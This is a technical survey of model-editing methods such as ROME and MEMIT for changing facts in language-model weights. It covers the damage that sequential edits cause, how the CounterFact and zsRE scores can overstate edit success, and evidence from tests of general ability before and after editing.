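# Damage from repeated model editing, and how edit success is overstated

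## How facts are written into a model's weights and how the result is scored

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes a trained language model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining the model. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong and others go out of date, but retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is far too expensive. An editing method takes a request such as "the headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow" and alters a small part of the model so that it completes the sentence with "Glasgow", gives the same answer when the sentence is reworded, and keeps its other answers unchanged. The most studied methods do this by overwriting some of the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

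Early results looked close to perfect. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and by their measure the edit succeeded in nearly all of 7,500 test cases. Later, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied edits one after another to the same model and found that it lost earlier edits and general ability, at first gradually and then all at once. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models write their answers freely and found that six editing methods corrected 38.5% of a model's errors on average, where earlier papers had reported about 96%. Both findings depend on how an edit changes the weights and on what counts as success.

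### The feed-forward block as a memory

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

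Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the block as a memory. Each row of the first matrix is a key, which responds more or less strongly to the incoming vector. Each key has a corresponding value in the second matrix, and the block's output is the sum of the values weighted by the responses. To test this idea, they took 160 random keys from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as phrases ending in a time range. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most matched the actual continuation of its key's strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. A typical input also activates hundreds of keys per layer, so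 it would be wrong to picture each fact as stored in a single key-value pair.

Editing methods use a coarser version of the same picture. They treat the second matrix as the whole memory and call it W. The key k is now the full vector that enters W, and the value v is the vector that comes out:

v = Wk

In GPT-2 XL, k has 6,400 entries and v has 1,600. Every fact that passes through the layer uses the same matrix W, so changing it for one key can alter the output for others.

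### Finding the place, then rewriting it

Locate-then-edit methods first have to choose where to edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this by causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the subject's tokens, which makes the correct answer less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its clean state, to measure how much of the answer's probability comes back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token the feed-forward blocks mattered more than attention, since restoring feed-forward outputs over several consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention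 outputs recovered 1.6. Meng, Bau and colleagues therefore edit W in a middle layer, at the subject's last token.

The edit has two steps. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes them as an unusual kind of fine-tuning.

The first step computes a key k and a target value v′ without changing any weights. The editor runs the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averages the vectors that enter W to get k. To find v′, it treats the block's output at that token as a free variable and adjusts it by gradient descent, making the new answer more probable in small steps until the model produces "Glasgow". In the original method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a second term in the loss penalises changes to how the model continues "Gazi University is a", so that the model still describes it as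 a university.

Step two is algebra. ROME looks for the matrix W′ that disturbs the outputs for existing keys as little as possible while meeting the condition W′k = v′ exactly. The solution is

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

W is the matrix before the edit and W′ is the matrix after it. v′ − Wk is the gap between the wanted output and the present one. C is the matrix KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. Meng, Bau and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 token positions in Wikipedia. The raised T turns a column into a row, C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k equals v′. The added part is one column times one row, so it is a matrix of rank one.

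If W is the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where V holds the stored values. Adding the condition W′k = v′ with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and the condition then determines Λ.

### A small edit by hand

Let W be a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that every key returns itself. The subject's key is k = (2, 1), so its old value is also (2, 1). Suppose step one has produced the target v′ = (2, 6). For simplicity, let C be the identity matrix, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do in their analysis in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. The gap between the old value and the target is (0, 5), and kᵀk is 5. Multiplying the column (0, 5) by the row (2, 1) and dividing by 5 gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). Adding it to W gives W′, with rows (1, 0) and (2,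 2). The edit works because the second entry of W′k is 2·2 + 2·1 = 6, as required, and the first is still 2.

The edit can also change the output for keys other than k. The key (1, 0) overlaps with k, and the edit changes its output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The key (1, −2) is perpendicular to k, so its output is still (1, −2).

The matrix C is meant to limit this. Suppose ordinary text uses the first coordinate much more than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The formula then gives W′ with rows (1, 0) and (1.25, 3.5). The subject's key still returns (2, 6), and the common key (1, 0) now returns (1, 1.25), a smaller disturbance than under the simpler formula. The disturbance to the rare key (0, 1) is larger, since it now returns (0, 3.5) instead of (0, 2). C shifts the side effects toward directions that ordinary text seldom uses, but it does not remove them.

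### Many facts in one update

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. It replaces the exact condition by a compromise, choosing the W′ that minimises

λ‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²

The columns of K₀ are keys whose outputs should stay the same. The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to insert, and V₁ holds their target values in the same order. The double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries, and λ sets how much preservation counts against insertion. This too has a closed solution:

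W′ = W + (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

with C = K₀K₀ᵀ. In the small example, with λC equal to the identity, the second entry for the subject's key comes out at 5.17 instead of 6. MEMIT accepts such a miss in exchange for less disturbance elsewhere. It also spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8, and each layer in turn closes its share of the remaining gap.

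Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) showed in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that ROME and MEMIT both balance preservation and memorization, but differ in whether they treat memorization as an exact condition or a squared error. They also derived EMMET, a batch version of ROME that handled up to 10,000 facts in one update with results much like MEMIT's. AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family, adds a projection meant to keep the update from changing the outputs for preserved keys.

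Fine-tuning edits a model by running gradient descent on its weights, often in one layer and with a limit on how much they can change. MEND uses a separate network, trained in advance, to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and keeps a codebook of edits. When an input comes close to a stored key, the stored value overwrites one of the model's intermediate activations. WISE writes edits into a side memory, and a router sends each prompt to either that memory or the original weights.

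### Single, batch and sequential editing

In single editing, the experimenter applies one edit to the original model, scores it, and starts again from the original for the next. Nothing accumulates. In batch editing, one weight change inserts many facts at once, again starting from the original model. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the matrix that the last one left behind:

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + ΔWₙ

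where ΔWₙ is the change for the n-th edit. The editor computes the gap v′ − Wk on the already edited matrix, so whatever earlier edits did to W feeds into later ones.

Many experiments combine batch and sequential editing. "Ten thousand edits" can mean one MEMIT update, 10,000 ROME updates in a row, or 100 updates of 100 facts each, as in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing* by Gupta and colleagues. The timing of scoring also matters, because a method can score well on each new edit while steadily losing old ones. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing* scored all 10,000 facts after the last update, so forgotten edits lower the result. In their 2024 forgetting study, Gupta and colleagues scored each edit as they made it and counted forgotten edits separately.

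### CounterFact and zsRE

Almost all of this work uses two datasets. Meng, Bau and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to write into the model, which should have a low probability before the edit. One record takes the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" and changes the answer from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the answer should still be Ankara. The neighbourhood prompts test whether the edit spills over onto similar subjects, where this is most likely because their keys are similar.

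The zsRE dataset (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions with true answers. A sample record pairs the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the answer 1958. It also includes a reworded version of the question and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia, ended. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the rewordings come from translating the question into another language and back, and the unrelated questions come from Natural Questions, a separate question-answering dataset.

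True facts are easier to insert than false ones, since the model may already lean toward them. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli also found that edits made with zsRE questions often failed when they prompted for the same facts as sentences to complete ("The architect of Villa Kampen is"). The model failed to produce the new answer in about 70% of cases, even though the edits had succeeded as questions, so they ran their main experiments on CounterFact. The unrelated zsRE questions are also an insensitive test of side effects. In the ROME paper, the score on them stayed between 23.2% and 24.9% for every editor, including some that did heavy damage to neighbouring facts in CounterFact.

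### What the scores count

Papers report three main scores. Edit success (also called efficacy or reliability) is measured on the prompt used for the edit, generalization on rewordings of that prompt, and locality (also called specificity or the neighbourhood score) on prompts whose answers should not change. Papers use these names for scores based on two quite different rules for marking an answer right.

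On CounterFact, an edit usually counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, P(Glasgow) > P(Ankara). Generalization applies the same test to the rewordings. Locality reverses the test, so Ankara must be more probable than Glasgow on a neighbourhood prompt. The model need not actually produce either word. A common summary, the Score, is the harmonic mean of the three percentages.

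On zsRE, the usual score is the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing. The scorer feeds in the question and checks whether the model's most probable next token is the first token of the reference answer. It then appends the correct token, whatever the model predicted, and checks the next one, continuing until the reference answer ends. This procedure inflates the score because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Edit success and generalization use the new answer as the reference, and locality uses the dataset's answer to the unrelated question.

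Unedited models get different baseline scores under the two rules. The table compares unedited and edited models, with scores in percent. The GPT-J figures come from the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues, and those for Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, come from *Norm Anchors* by Liu and colleagues. The long run on Llama-3-8B used 20,877 edits for CounterFact and 19,086 for zsRE.

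| Model and edits | CounterFact edit success | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | zsRE edit success | zsRE generalization | zsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts in one MEMIT batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 ROME edits in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
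| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 | 36.1 | 35.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, about 20,000 MEMIT edits in sequence | 50.95 | 50.95 | 49.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A model that has lost all knowledge scores near 50% on CounterFact. Its output no longer depends on the prompt, so the score depends only on which of two answers, such as two city names, the model happens to rate higher. The new and old answers come from the same pool of cities, languages or professions, so over thousands of records the model rates the new one higher about half the time. The last row fits this pattern almost exactly. Rewordings give the same result as the original prompt (both 50.95), as they must if the prompt makes no difference. Success and locality also add up to 100, because they apply opposite tests to the same pair of answers.

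This makes the middle of the CounterFact scale easy to misread. If lost edits behave like coin tosses, a model with half its edits intact would have an edit success of 75%, not 50%. The summary Score can also be higher for a badly damaged model than for a healthy one. In the MEMIT paper's results, GPT-J scores 22.4 before any editing and 50.3 after the 10,000 sequential ROME edits.

On zsRE the floor is near zero, because a broken model has almost no chance of producing the right token among tens of thousands. The ruined Llama-3-8B scores near zero on all three measures. The ruined GPT-J does so only on locality, and it still gets about a fifth of the edited answers right.

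An undamaged model scores well below 100% on zsRE locality, but well above zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of the locality questions. Its answers agreed with the dataset's in 33% of cases. In the other 67%, it still matched 37.6% of the answer tokens under teacher forcing, because later tokens are often easy to guess from earlier ones. After "Massachusetts", for example, "Institute of Technology" is an easy guess regardless of the question. The MEMIT batch's 26.6% in the table is therefore a good result, because it is close to the 27.0% measured before editing. A large rise can be a warning sign. In the *Norm Anchors* experiments, an editor called UltraEdit raised Llama-3-8B's zsRE locality from 32.1% to 50.3%, which means that it changed many answers to questions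 the edits were not supposed to affect.

None of these scores is based on the text a model writes. Some papers therefore add generation entropy, which measures how varied the two- and three-token sequences in the model's output are and falls when the model repeats itself. In the MEMIT paper's tests, fine-tuning GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact facts brought edit success to 99.4%, but generation entropy fell from 622 to 294. The paper describes this as complete generation failure.

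## Following a model through hundreds of edits

Results in the paper that introduced MEMIT already suggested that the effects of successive edits do not simply accumulate. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J. Inserting them in one batch with MEMIT gave an edit success of 96.7%, while inserting them in sequence with ROME gave 21.0%, slightly below the unedited model's score. MEND reached only 19.4%. Plain fine-tuning reached 69.6%, and they suggested that it did better than ROME because it applies its training objective only once.

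A repeat of the comparison on CounterFact covered 17 run lengths between 1 and 10,000 facts. ROME did well up to 10 edits and got worse from 32 on. MEND did well with a single edit, declined quickly at 6, and lost all effect on the edited facts before reaching 1,000.

These results have two possible explanations. ROME may be the cruder method, because it requires an exact fit in one layer, whereas MEMIT spreads a looser fit over six. Or the damage may come from editing in sequence, which was done only with ROME. A score taken at the end of a run also cannot show how the model changed during the run.

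### One edit at a time, with measurements along the way

In their 2024 forgetting study, Gupta and colleagues measured the models while the edits were being made. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts and wrote them into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. Using four samples helped them distinguish general patterns from effects of a particular ordering. No subject appears twice within a sample, so no edit should overwrite an earlier one.

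After each edit they scored the new fact, its rewordings and its neighbourhood prompts by the usual CounterFact rule. Every ten edits they retested all the edits that had succeeded so far and counted how many the model had lost. At about the same interval they gave the model four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The model had to judge whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences paraphrase each other, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a sentence is acceptable English. Each task had 200 examples, split evenly between the two answers. The prompts included a few solved examples, because neither model could do the tasks without them. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's positive answers that are right and the share of the positive examples it finds.

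With ROME, new edits succeeded almost every time for at least the first hundred, so testing only the latest edit would have revealed no problem. Over the same edits, locality fell steadily, the share of forgotten edits rose slowly and the task scores gradually declined. Gupta and colleagues call this stage gradual forgetting. Since no two edits share a subject, every forgotten fact is also evidence that ROME's edits affect facts they were not meant to change.

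Then all the measures worsened abruptly at about the same point. The model lost a large share of its earlier edits, new edits began to fail, and F1 on the tasks dropped to zero. Gupta and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. It happened after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000 in another. An F1 of zero means that the model no longer identified any positive example correctly, whereas random guessing on a balanced task scores about 50%.

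The text GPT-J wrote after this point was just as bad. Given a sentence about the network that aired *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*, it repeated "CBS" dozens of times. It repeated "Finnish" over and over when given a prompt about the language people use in Kentucky, and it answered one about Toronto's twin city with a string of commas, "and"s and word fragments.

The CounterFact rule probably understates the forgetting, since even a broken model passes it about half the time by chance.

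The MEMIT paper's curves show ROME getting worse much sooner, from 32 edits. The two findings are compatible because Gupta and colleagues scored each new edit immediately after making it, while Meng and colleagues scored the whole set of facts after the last edit. Forgetting and damage to neighbouring facts therefore lower Meng and colleagues' scores from the beginning.

### How other editors and newer models fared

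Models withstood more edits with MEMIT than with ROME. Gupta and colleagues also applied MEMIT one fact at a time, extending the first sample to 2,000 facts for GPT-J. New edits failed somewhat more often than with ROME, but the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits. The abrupt phase began after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and about 4,000 on GPT-2 XL. GPT-J is the larger model, but two models are too few to draw a conclusion about size.

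GPT-J kept its task scores until the abrupt phase, while GPT-2 XL declined gradually and lost its ability to detect paraphrases long before then. A model can therefore lose a particular skill while its edits still appear to work.

With MEND, the model lost all earlier edits and all ability on the tasks within the first 100 edits in every sample. Gupta and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, restricted to the layer ROME edits and to small changes in each weight. The model learned nearly every new fact but soon forgot it, so at any moment it held only a handful of its earlier edits. Its task scores declined gradually, with no sudden drop. Without the limit on weight changes, the model degraded at once.

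Newer models hold up no better under repeated editing. *O-Edit* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral. Scoring was based only on the model's most probable token. Both editors still worked at 200 edits but declined rapidly past 500.

Li and Chu (2025) found that models get worse at both taking up new facts and retaining old ones as edits accumulate. In a 2024 paper, they had called the weakening of edits "knowledge attenuation". Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B with MEMIT in batches of 20 and re-tested every earlier batch after each new one. MEMIT's effectiveness fell rapidly as they added batches, and results were no better at the end of their longer runs of 1,000 edits.

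### The same facts in one batch

An edit can make a matrix forget an earlier one even when the matrix could store both. In the 2 × 2 example above, with C as the identity, ROME's edit produced a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 2), which returns (2, 6) for the key (2, 1). Suppose a second edit asks for the value (1, 1) at the key (1, 0). The edited matrix returns (1, 2) for that key, so the gap is (0, −1), and ROME's formula changes the second row to (1, 2). The matrix now returns (1, 1) for the second key, but it returns (2, 4) instead of (2, 6) for the first.

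Applying the two edits in the opposite order gives the second row (2.2, 1.6). The key (2, 1) then returns the requested (2, 6), but the key (1, 0) returns (1, 2.2) instead of (1, 1). In both orders, the second edit damages the first. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 4) satisfies both requests exactly, and a batch editor such as EMMET finds this matrix because it solves for both facts together.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either one by one or in a batch. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable one. When the facts were written one by one, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, with sharp drops in edit success and in accuracy on GLUE's sentiment task. Batch editing still worked at 10,000. The schedule alone explains this difference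 because the editor stayed the same, whereas the MEMIT paper had compared different editors on different schedules.

How many edits an editor can make before it fails depends heavily on what it retains from earlier ones. Sequential MEMIT treats each edit as the first, and is designed to preserve only the outputs for keys from ordinary text. AlphaEdit is designed to preserve both these outputs and those for the keys of all earlier edits. When Liu and colleagues added this protection to MEMIT and EMMET, they lasted for thousands of edits instead of hundreds, but could still eventually fail.

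They then built a sequential editor that, after n edits, produces exactly the same matrix as a single batch edit of those n facts. It computes each fact's key and target on the original model and adds them to running totals. After each new fact, it uses the totals to recompute the edited matrix from the original weights.

On Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Alibaba, this editor had an edit success of 97.6% after 2,000 CounterFact facts and 91.3% after 10,000, identical to the batch editing scores. An editor can therefore add facts one at a time without wrecking the model. Adding more facts still lowered success, by about six points between 2,000 and 10,000, even with batch editing.

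Rounding errors accumulate from edit to edit in a variant of the same editor, which computes each new matrix, and the inverse matrix that the formula needs, from the previous step's results rather than from the original weights. The two versions are identical in exact arithmetic, but with ordinary 32-bit numbers these errors lowered the variant's edit success after 10,000 facts to 81.2%, ten points below the other version's.

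The exact match with batch editing holds only if the editor treats each layer independently. In standard MEMIT, changing an early layer alters the keys that reach later ones. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that computes each target on the model as edited so far. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B, it reached 93.8%, against 92.1% for standard batch MEMIT, so it performed at least as well as batch editing in this test without matching it exactly.

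They also ran other editors one fact at a time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives edit success in percent. RLEdit trains a network like MEND's with reinforcement learning, and PMET refines MEMIT. SimIE and HSE take earlier edits into account.

| Method | CounterFact, 300 edits | CounterFact, 6,000 edits | zsRE, 300 edits | zsRE, 6,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
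| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLEdit | 88.0 | 0 | 93.8 | 0 |
| PMET | 79.7 | 0 | 96.8 | 0 |
| SimIE | 98.8 | 0 | 96.5 | 74.8 |
| HSE | 99.3 | 64.6 | 98.5 | 97.8 |
| MEMIT, batch-equivalent | 99.3 | 96.4 | 97.4 | 97.7 |

SimIE, HSE and the batch-equivalent editor would have looked nearly equal on CounterFact if testing had stopped at 300 edits, but their results differ widely at 6,000. Results also depend on the dataset. HSE lost a third of its CounterFact edits but almost none of its zsRE edits, which insert true facts.

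Fine-tuning scored zeros in Liu and colleagues' study but took in nearly every new fact in the forgetting study by Gupta and colleagues. The two studies trained and scored it differently. Gupta and colleagues tightly limited weight changes, scored each fact right after editing it and used the more lenient comparison of two answers. Liu and colleagues trained a small add-on to the weights for each fact, merged it into the model and required the new answer to be the most probable one.

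### Batches of intermediate size

An editor can also apply a series of medium-sized batches, but the evidence conflicts on whether this works better than one large batch. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, wrote 4,096 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B with MEMIT and EMMET, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. Four batches of 1,024 gave the best overall result. One batch of 4,096 did worst on edit success and generalization, although larger batches did less harm to neighbouring facts. Yang and colleagues, however, found that on QAEdit, their own question-answering dataset, MEMIT did best with all the facts in one batch, and its performance fell sharply as the batches shrank.

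Some of Yoon and colleagues' choices may explain this. They tuned λ, the weight on preserving existing outputs, at a batch size of 1,024, which favours that size. They edited a single early layer, whereas Liu and colleagues edited five. They also used the lenient two-answer comparison, which misses much of the damage. Even the best-performing batch size did substantial damage to neighbouring facts. In the tuning run for EMMET at 1,024, locality was 53.5%, compared with about 86% for a model with a single edit.

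MEMIT's formula may explain why edit success and locality moved in opposite directions. In a single batch, MEMIT penalises any change from the original matrix, and one update has to balance that penalty against storing all 4,096 facts. In a series of four batches, it penalises each batch only for changes from the matrix that the previous batch left. The total change can therefore be larger, which lets more edits succeed but does more damage to neighbouring facts.

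*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) tested GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with batches of up to 2,048 edits and found that performance generally drops as the batch grows.

The best batch size also depends on the editor. Yang and colleagues found that FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, works best on one fact at a time and degrades drastically with larger batches. They suggest this is because FT-M minimises the error over the whole batch, which may leave some individual facts poorly learned, whereas MEMIT works out a separate target for each fact before combining them. The evidence for batch editing over long sequences is therefore strong for MEMIT and its relatives but does not apply to every editor.

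### Accumulated damage or one bad edit

Curves of this kind show when a model fails but not why. Gupta and colleagues also measured how far the edited layer had moved from its original weights, and found that the distance grew slowly and then jumped when the model collapsed. They concluded that the layer had drifted until the rest of the model could no longer use its output. That is plausible, but the curves would look the same if editing one particular fact broke the model and that fact happened to come up at that point in the sample. Liu and colleagues likewise object that most earlier work described the symptoms of collapse, and they look for the cause in the growth of the edited weights.

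The number of edits a model survives hints at how the damage happens. If every edit had the same small chance of wrecking the model, runs would end at very different lengths, just as the number of die rolls needed to get a six varies widely. Runs would end at similar lengths if the damage built up evenly. ROME broke models after anywhere between 100 and 1,000 edits. MEMIT was more consistent, breaking GPT-J shortly before 1,500 edits and GPT-2 XL at around 4,000.

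This pattern fits a single bad edit with ROME and accumulated damage with MEMIT, but four samples are weak evidence. Gupta and colleagues tested this directly by applying the suspect edit by itself to an unedited model. The edit broke the model when made with ROME but left it working when made with MEMIT.

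## Testing general ability before and after editing

Edit scores cover only the edited facts and a sample of other facts. To find other damage, researchers test the model on unrelated tasks before and after editing, measure how well it predicts ordinary text, or check how repetitive its writing is, but each method misses some of the damage.

### Task scores, perplexity and fluency

Task suites test particular skills. Besides GLUE, which Gupta and colleagues used in their forgetting study, the most common is MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects such as law, history and computer science. *MetaKE* (2026) uses GLUE's sentiment task to check basic comprehension, its grammar task to check sensitivity to linguistic form, and MMLU to check broad knowledge and reasoning. Other studies add GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems that the model must work through in writing.

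A broken model's score depends on the scoring method. If its answer is taken to be whichever of MMLU's four options it gives the highest probability, it still gets about 25% right by chance. If the answer has to appear in the text it writes, a model that writes nonsense scores zero. F1, a common score on GLUE, also depends on which answer a broken model repeats. When half the examples are positive, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 67% and always answering "no" gives zero, although both are right half the time.

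Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text written by people. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and higher values are worse. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities ranging from near the original value to about 50,000. Task scores generally fell as perplexity rose, but scores on two question-answering tasks reached their minimum early. Yang and colleagues recommend using perplexity to detect drastic change, not to make fine comparisons. Perplexity is also less suited to masked diffusion models, because their likelihoods can only be estimated, so *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language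 Models* (2026) uses task accuracy instead.

Fluency scores such as generation entropy detect repetition but not varied nonsense. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a single edit left GPT-2 XL with a perplexity of 6,275. The model scored 54.6% on PIQA, a test of choosing the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task, where guessing would be expected to score 50%. Yet its locality score was perfect, and its fluency score of 612 was only 5% below that of a much less damaged edited model, which scored 70.8% on PIQA.

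Fluent text can also contain new errors. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) found that in longer passages, ROME tends to change far more of the surrounding facts than MEND or fine-tuning does, and that the usual short-answer tests do not detect this.

### Losses across eight tasks

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-weight models from Meta, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, with facts from zsRE. They tested general ability on eight tasks, which were solving mathematics problems, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, two kinds of question answering, choosing the next line of a dialogue, summarising chats, finding names in text and judging sentiment. The prompts contained instructions but no solved examples.

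One of the four editors, KN (Knowledge Neurons), looks for neurons linked to a fact and changes the weights attached to them. A single KN edit, which altered less than 1% of the weights, reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task. Guessing would give about 50% on the sentiment task, so a score near zero suggests the model no longer wrote either of the two permitted answers. With ROME, scores fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated.

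Gu and colleagues tested MEND and MEMIT with batches of different sizes. A single update usually did more harm to general ability when the batch was larger, and repeated batches increased the damage. Batch editing reduces the damage from long sequences of edits, as Liu and colleagues later showed, but large updates still do harm.

Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to excessive weight changes that make the model overfit to the edited facts. After 15 ROME edits, GPT-2 XL's edited weights had moved about seven times as far from the originals as after one. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since weight change and damage both grow with the number of edits. As a remedy, they propose RECT, which discards the smaller weight changes. They used only one editing dataset and left open whether their findings about RECT hold for longer runs.

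### How many edits a model tolerates

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited several models by adding CounterFact facts one at a time. They scored MMLU from the text the models generated, so a broken model could score zero. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent. Before editing, Llama-2-7B scored 45.9% and Mistral-7B scored 62.3%.

| Editor | Model | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits |
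|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama-2-7B | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | not reported |
| ROME | Mistral-7B | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0 | not reported |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0 |
| PMET | Llama-2-7B | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| PMET | Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | Llama-2-7B | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| GRACE | Llama-2-7B | 38.2 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |

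Li and colleagues concluded that most editing methods are safe for no more than a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which the researchers call the muting effect.

Reasoning can fail while the model still writes readable English. One GSM8K problem describes a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited Llama-2-7B correctly gave a total of 366. After 50 edits with ROME, the model answered 9, and after 50 with MEMIT, it answered 306, both times in ordinary sentences.

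The number of edits a model tolerates varies greatly between studies. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (Lin, Beigi and colleagues, 2024) also edited Llama-2-7B, using 100 zsRE facts, and tested it on eight benchmarks. With MEMIT, the model's MMLU score fell to 25.3% after only 20 edits. After 100 MEND edits, the model scored zero on every benchmark except MMLU, where it scored at chance. GRACE left all eight scores unchanged.

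GRACE's settings may explain the conflicting results. Lin and colleagues let it apply an edit only to prompts very close to the stored key. This protected unrelated prompts, but the model recalled only 30.2% of the edits when they reworded the question. They warn that a looser limit improves this figure but reduces general ability. MEND's steady scores in Li and colleagues' study are harder to interpret, because the study measured abilities but not edit success, and edits that had little effect would also leave MMLU scores unchanged.

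Li and colleagues also concluded that larger models suffer less, but their evidence is weak. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. After ten ROME edits, MMLU scores fell to zero in the two smallest models and stayed above 22% in the next two, but fell to 1.9% and 2.6% in the two largest. The unedited models all scored between 24% and 28%, about the same as guessing, so lost knowledge could not be detected from these scores. Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights under ROME. The larger model kept more of its ability in programming and in other languages, but declined just as much on knowledge questions.

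The evidence on instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, is also mixed. After 100 MEMIT edits, GSM8K accuracy fell from 14.4% to 9.9% in the base Llama-2-7B and only from 20.3% to 18.5% in the chat version. The result was the opposite with Mistral, where the instruction-tuned model scored zero on MMLU after 100 MEMIT edits while the base model still scored 24.6%. Li and colleagues' ROME results for the two Llama-2 versions are almost identical, even on GSM8K, where the unedited models differ by six points, so both sets of results may come from the same model. Lin and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped on knowledge questions but not on programming or multilingual tasks.

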